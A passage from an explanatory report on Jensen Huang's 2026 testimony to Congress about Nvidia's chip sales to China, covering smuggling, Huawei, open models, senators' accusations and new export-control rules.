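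*What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese data centres contain 1.5 gigawatts of banned AI chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, though newer chips do more work with the same power.

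Huang's answer to Scott also weakens what he told Ezra Klein in September, that each AI lab should judge its own products under existing law. He told senators in December that no company alone could stop smuggling, because a firm can follow the rules and still lose control of what happens after the sale. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position.

### First access to the newest chips

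The second principle in Huang's Senate statement was that America should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. He had told John Hamre much the same thing a year earlier.

Chip sales could erase most of the American advantage in compute without violating Huang's principle. If the United States had 51 of every 100 advanced chips and China had the other 49, America would still have more. The Commerce Department's January rule is stricter, because it caps shipments to China at half of American sales. Huang's principle also leaves out how long America's head start should be, which was the whole subject of Patel's objection.

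In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have written the principle into law by making chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia argued that American customers were not short of chips, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Mowshowitz writes that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made his feelings about that lobbying very clear to Huang at the hearing. If American customers already came first, the law would have required little of Nvidia beyond paperwork, though Nvidia could have supported the goal and still thought the bill a bad way to reach it.

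### Huawei's protected home market

In his statement to the House committees, Huang repeated his warning that a total ban would build up China's own chip industry. He wrote that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He added that restricting American suppliers can help companies such as Huawei grow in a protected home market.

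Governments have long used tariffs to shield new industries from established foreign firms while local companies learn and expand. Huang argues that American export controls protect Huawei in the same way. Chinese labs that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their money pays for better chips that Huawei can later sell abroad.

Huang's argument depends on Huawei losing sales if Nvidia returned. If Chinese buyers want 1,000 chips and Huawei can make only 100, it sells all 100 whether or not Nvidia supplies the rest, although it can charge more when Nvidia is absent. If Huawei could make 1,000, the ban would help it far more. The argument will get stronger as Huawei's output grows, but it was fairly weak in 2026 if Peter Wildeford was even roughly right that Huawei could meet only 1% to 4% of Chinese demand.

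Beijing was also protecting Huawei. Washington had licensed some sales of the H200 in 2026, but Nvidia told the securities regulator in August that the Chinese government had restricted them. During Huang's absence, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, which probably cost it little.

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, in which America gains power over China by getting it hooked on American chips. Amodei had rejected the idea in January. He wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry whether or not it could buy American chips, and that this would take many years, so selling it chips would only give it a boost in the meantime.

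### Open models and the pace of AI

Huang's third principle in the Senate was that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate, but he did not say whose models he meant. A year earlier he had told Hamre that China was well ahead in open models, so for now, defending open models partly means defending Chinese ones.

The principle is also hard to reconcile with his advice to hold back a product until it is ready. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if it proves dangerous. A lab that publishes a model can't recall it once people have downloaded it, so it has only one chance to judge whether the model is ready. Huang is correct that outsiders can examine an open model much more closely, and they may find faults its developer missed, but only after the release.

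In his written statement to the Senate, Huang did not mention how fast labs should develop AI. The subject of the hearing may well explain the omission.

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying in the opening remarks that losing the AI race is not an option and neither is sitting it out. He adds that the race is not simply about market share, which directly challenges Huang's idea of winning. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to rein in what she called unlimited development of AI. Scott and Warren disagreed about speed, but both wanted to stop Huang selling chips to China, so his call for speed had support among senators who opposed those sales.

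### What Huang conceded

Huang's position on China moved in some respects and stayed put in others.

| Subject | Huang earlier | Huang in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | There was no evidence of it (2025) | Smugglers are getting Nvidia's chips into China |
| Chinese military use | China was not training weapons on American chips | He was not aware of military use and would defer to the government |
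| Limits on sales | Nobody proposed shipping everything to China (April 2026) | National security must set the boundaries |
| Nvidia's place in geopolitics | For most of its history he never had to think about government (2025) | He did not see it clearly enough "until recently" |
| Effect of a ban | It strengthens Chinese chipmakers | The same |

His admission about smuggling is the most important change. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he had once claimed to be certain about both smuggling and weapons, but at the hearing he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall. Someone who doesn't know how an army uses his chips can't give much assurance that selling them is safe. Huang seemed to accept this, since he said he would leave such judgements to the government.

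Huang agreed that Washington should not permit every sale, as he had when he spoke to Hamre in 2025, but the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times treated this as a clear concession. He had not changed his mind about Huawei, and nothing he conceded concerned the speed of American AI development.

### How senators and commentators responded

Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China, as part of a deliberate strategy. She said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips there, some of them to Chinese military companies, and that Huang had denied smuggling even after it was front-page news. Many of those sales were presumably legal, because the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell the A800, the H800 and the H20 there at various times. Her complaint about the denials was stronger, because Huang had since said the smuggling was real.

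Republicans were just as hostile. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether Huang really expected senators to believe he was so naive, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Congress Clearly Frustrated as Embattled Nvidia Chief Plays Dumb*. Katie Britt of Alabama thought his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned his credibility and wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Banks told CNN that the testimony contained inconsistencies and that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied, according to Parks (2026) in *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*.

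Mowshowitz also thought it quite likely that Huang had lied under oath. In his view, Huang had spent years bullying Congress and its staff in order to sell chips to China, which worked only as long as nobody caught him. He thought Huang should have been humble at the hearing but had instead antagonised the senators further, though without a disastrous moment on camera. This is a reasonable account of the politics, but the charge of lying is harder to establish, because it requires showing that Huang knew better, and an answer of "I don't recall" is difficult to disprove.

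John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, had wanted to learn how Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive influenced "Nvidia's philosophy". An investigation may find that the relationship affected particular sales. But Huang's argument for selling chips to China is much the same one that Mowshowitz, Patel and Amodei had answered on its merits, without needing to know where he got it.

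The day before the Senate hearing, Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) criticised both sides from Beijing's point of view. The editorial called Huang's views zero-sum because he too wants America to have the best chips first and in the largest numbers. It predicted that frequent changes to US licensing rules would drive foreign buyers towards other suppliers, because buyers need to know they can maintain and expand a computing system over the years they use it. It also recalled that American restrictions on Huawei's telecoms equipment had not stopped China from building the world's largest 5G network.

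All this resembles Huang's own warnings, and a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that controls backfire. But the editorial also undercuts his hope of keeping China dependent on American technology. It said that China must base its AI on research and manufacturing it can sustain itself, whatever Congress does, and that it was proceeding at its own pace. If that is the government's real policy, Nvidia could sell chips in China for a few years without securing the lasting place there that Huang wanted.

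### Rented chips and the defence bill

Before Huang testified, Washington had already tightened the controls on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The older rules mainly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Scott said this happened in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

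*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) suggests the rule could have a large effect. It cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs. But this is only one lab's expectation, and the rule may not cut off access entirely, since officials can grant licences and smaller arrangements may fall below the threshold. If the forecast is right, the rule would lengthen the American lead that Amodei wanted to use for safety.

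Congress was considering tighter export controls. Scott told Huang that export-control bills from Banks, Ricketts and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania belonged in the annual defence bill, and that he hoped Huang would fully support them. Lawmakers like to attach such measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Warren said Huang had lobbied successfully against similar provisions in 2025 and that members were working to pass them this time.

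The administration was divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured keeping China reliant on American technology, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the lead. The Banking Committee had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. On 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval before acting on the stricter chip controls.
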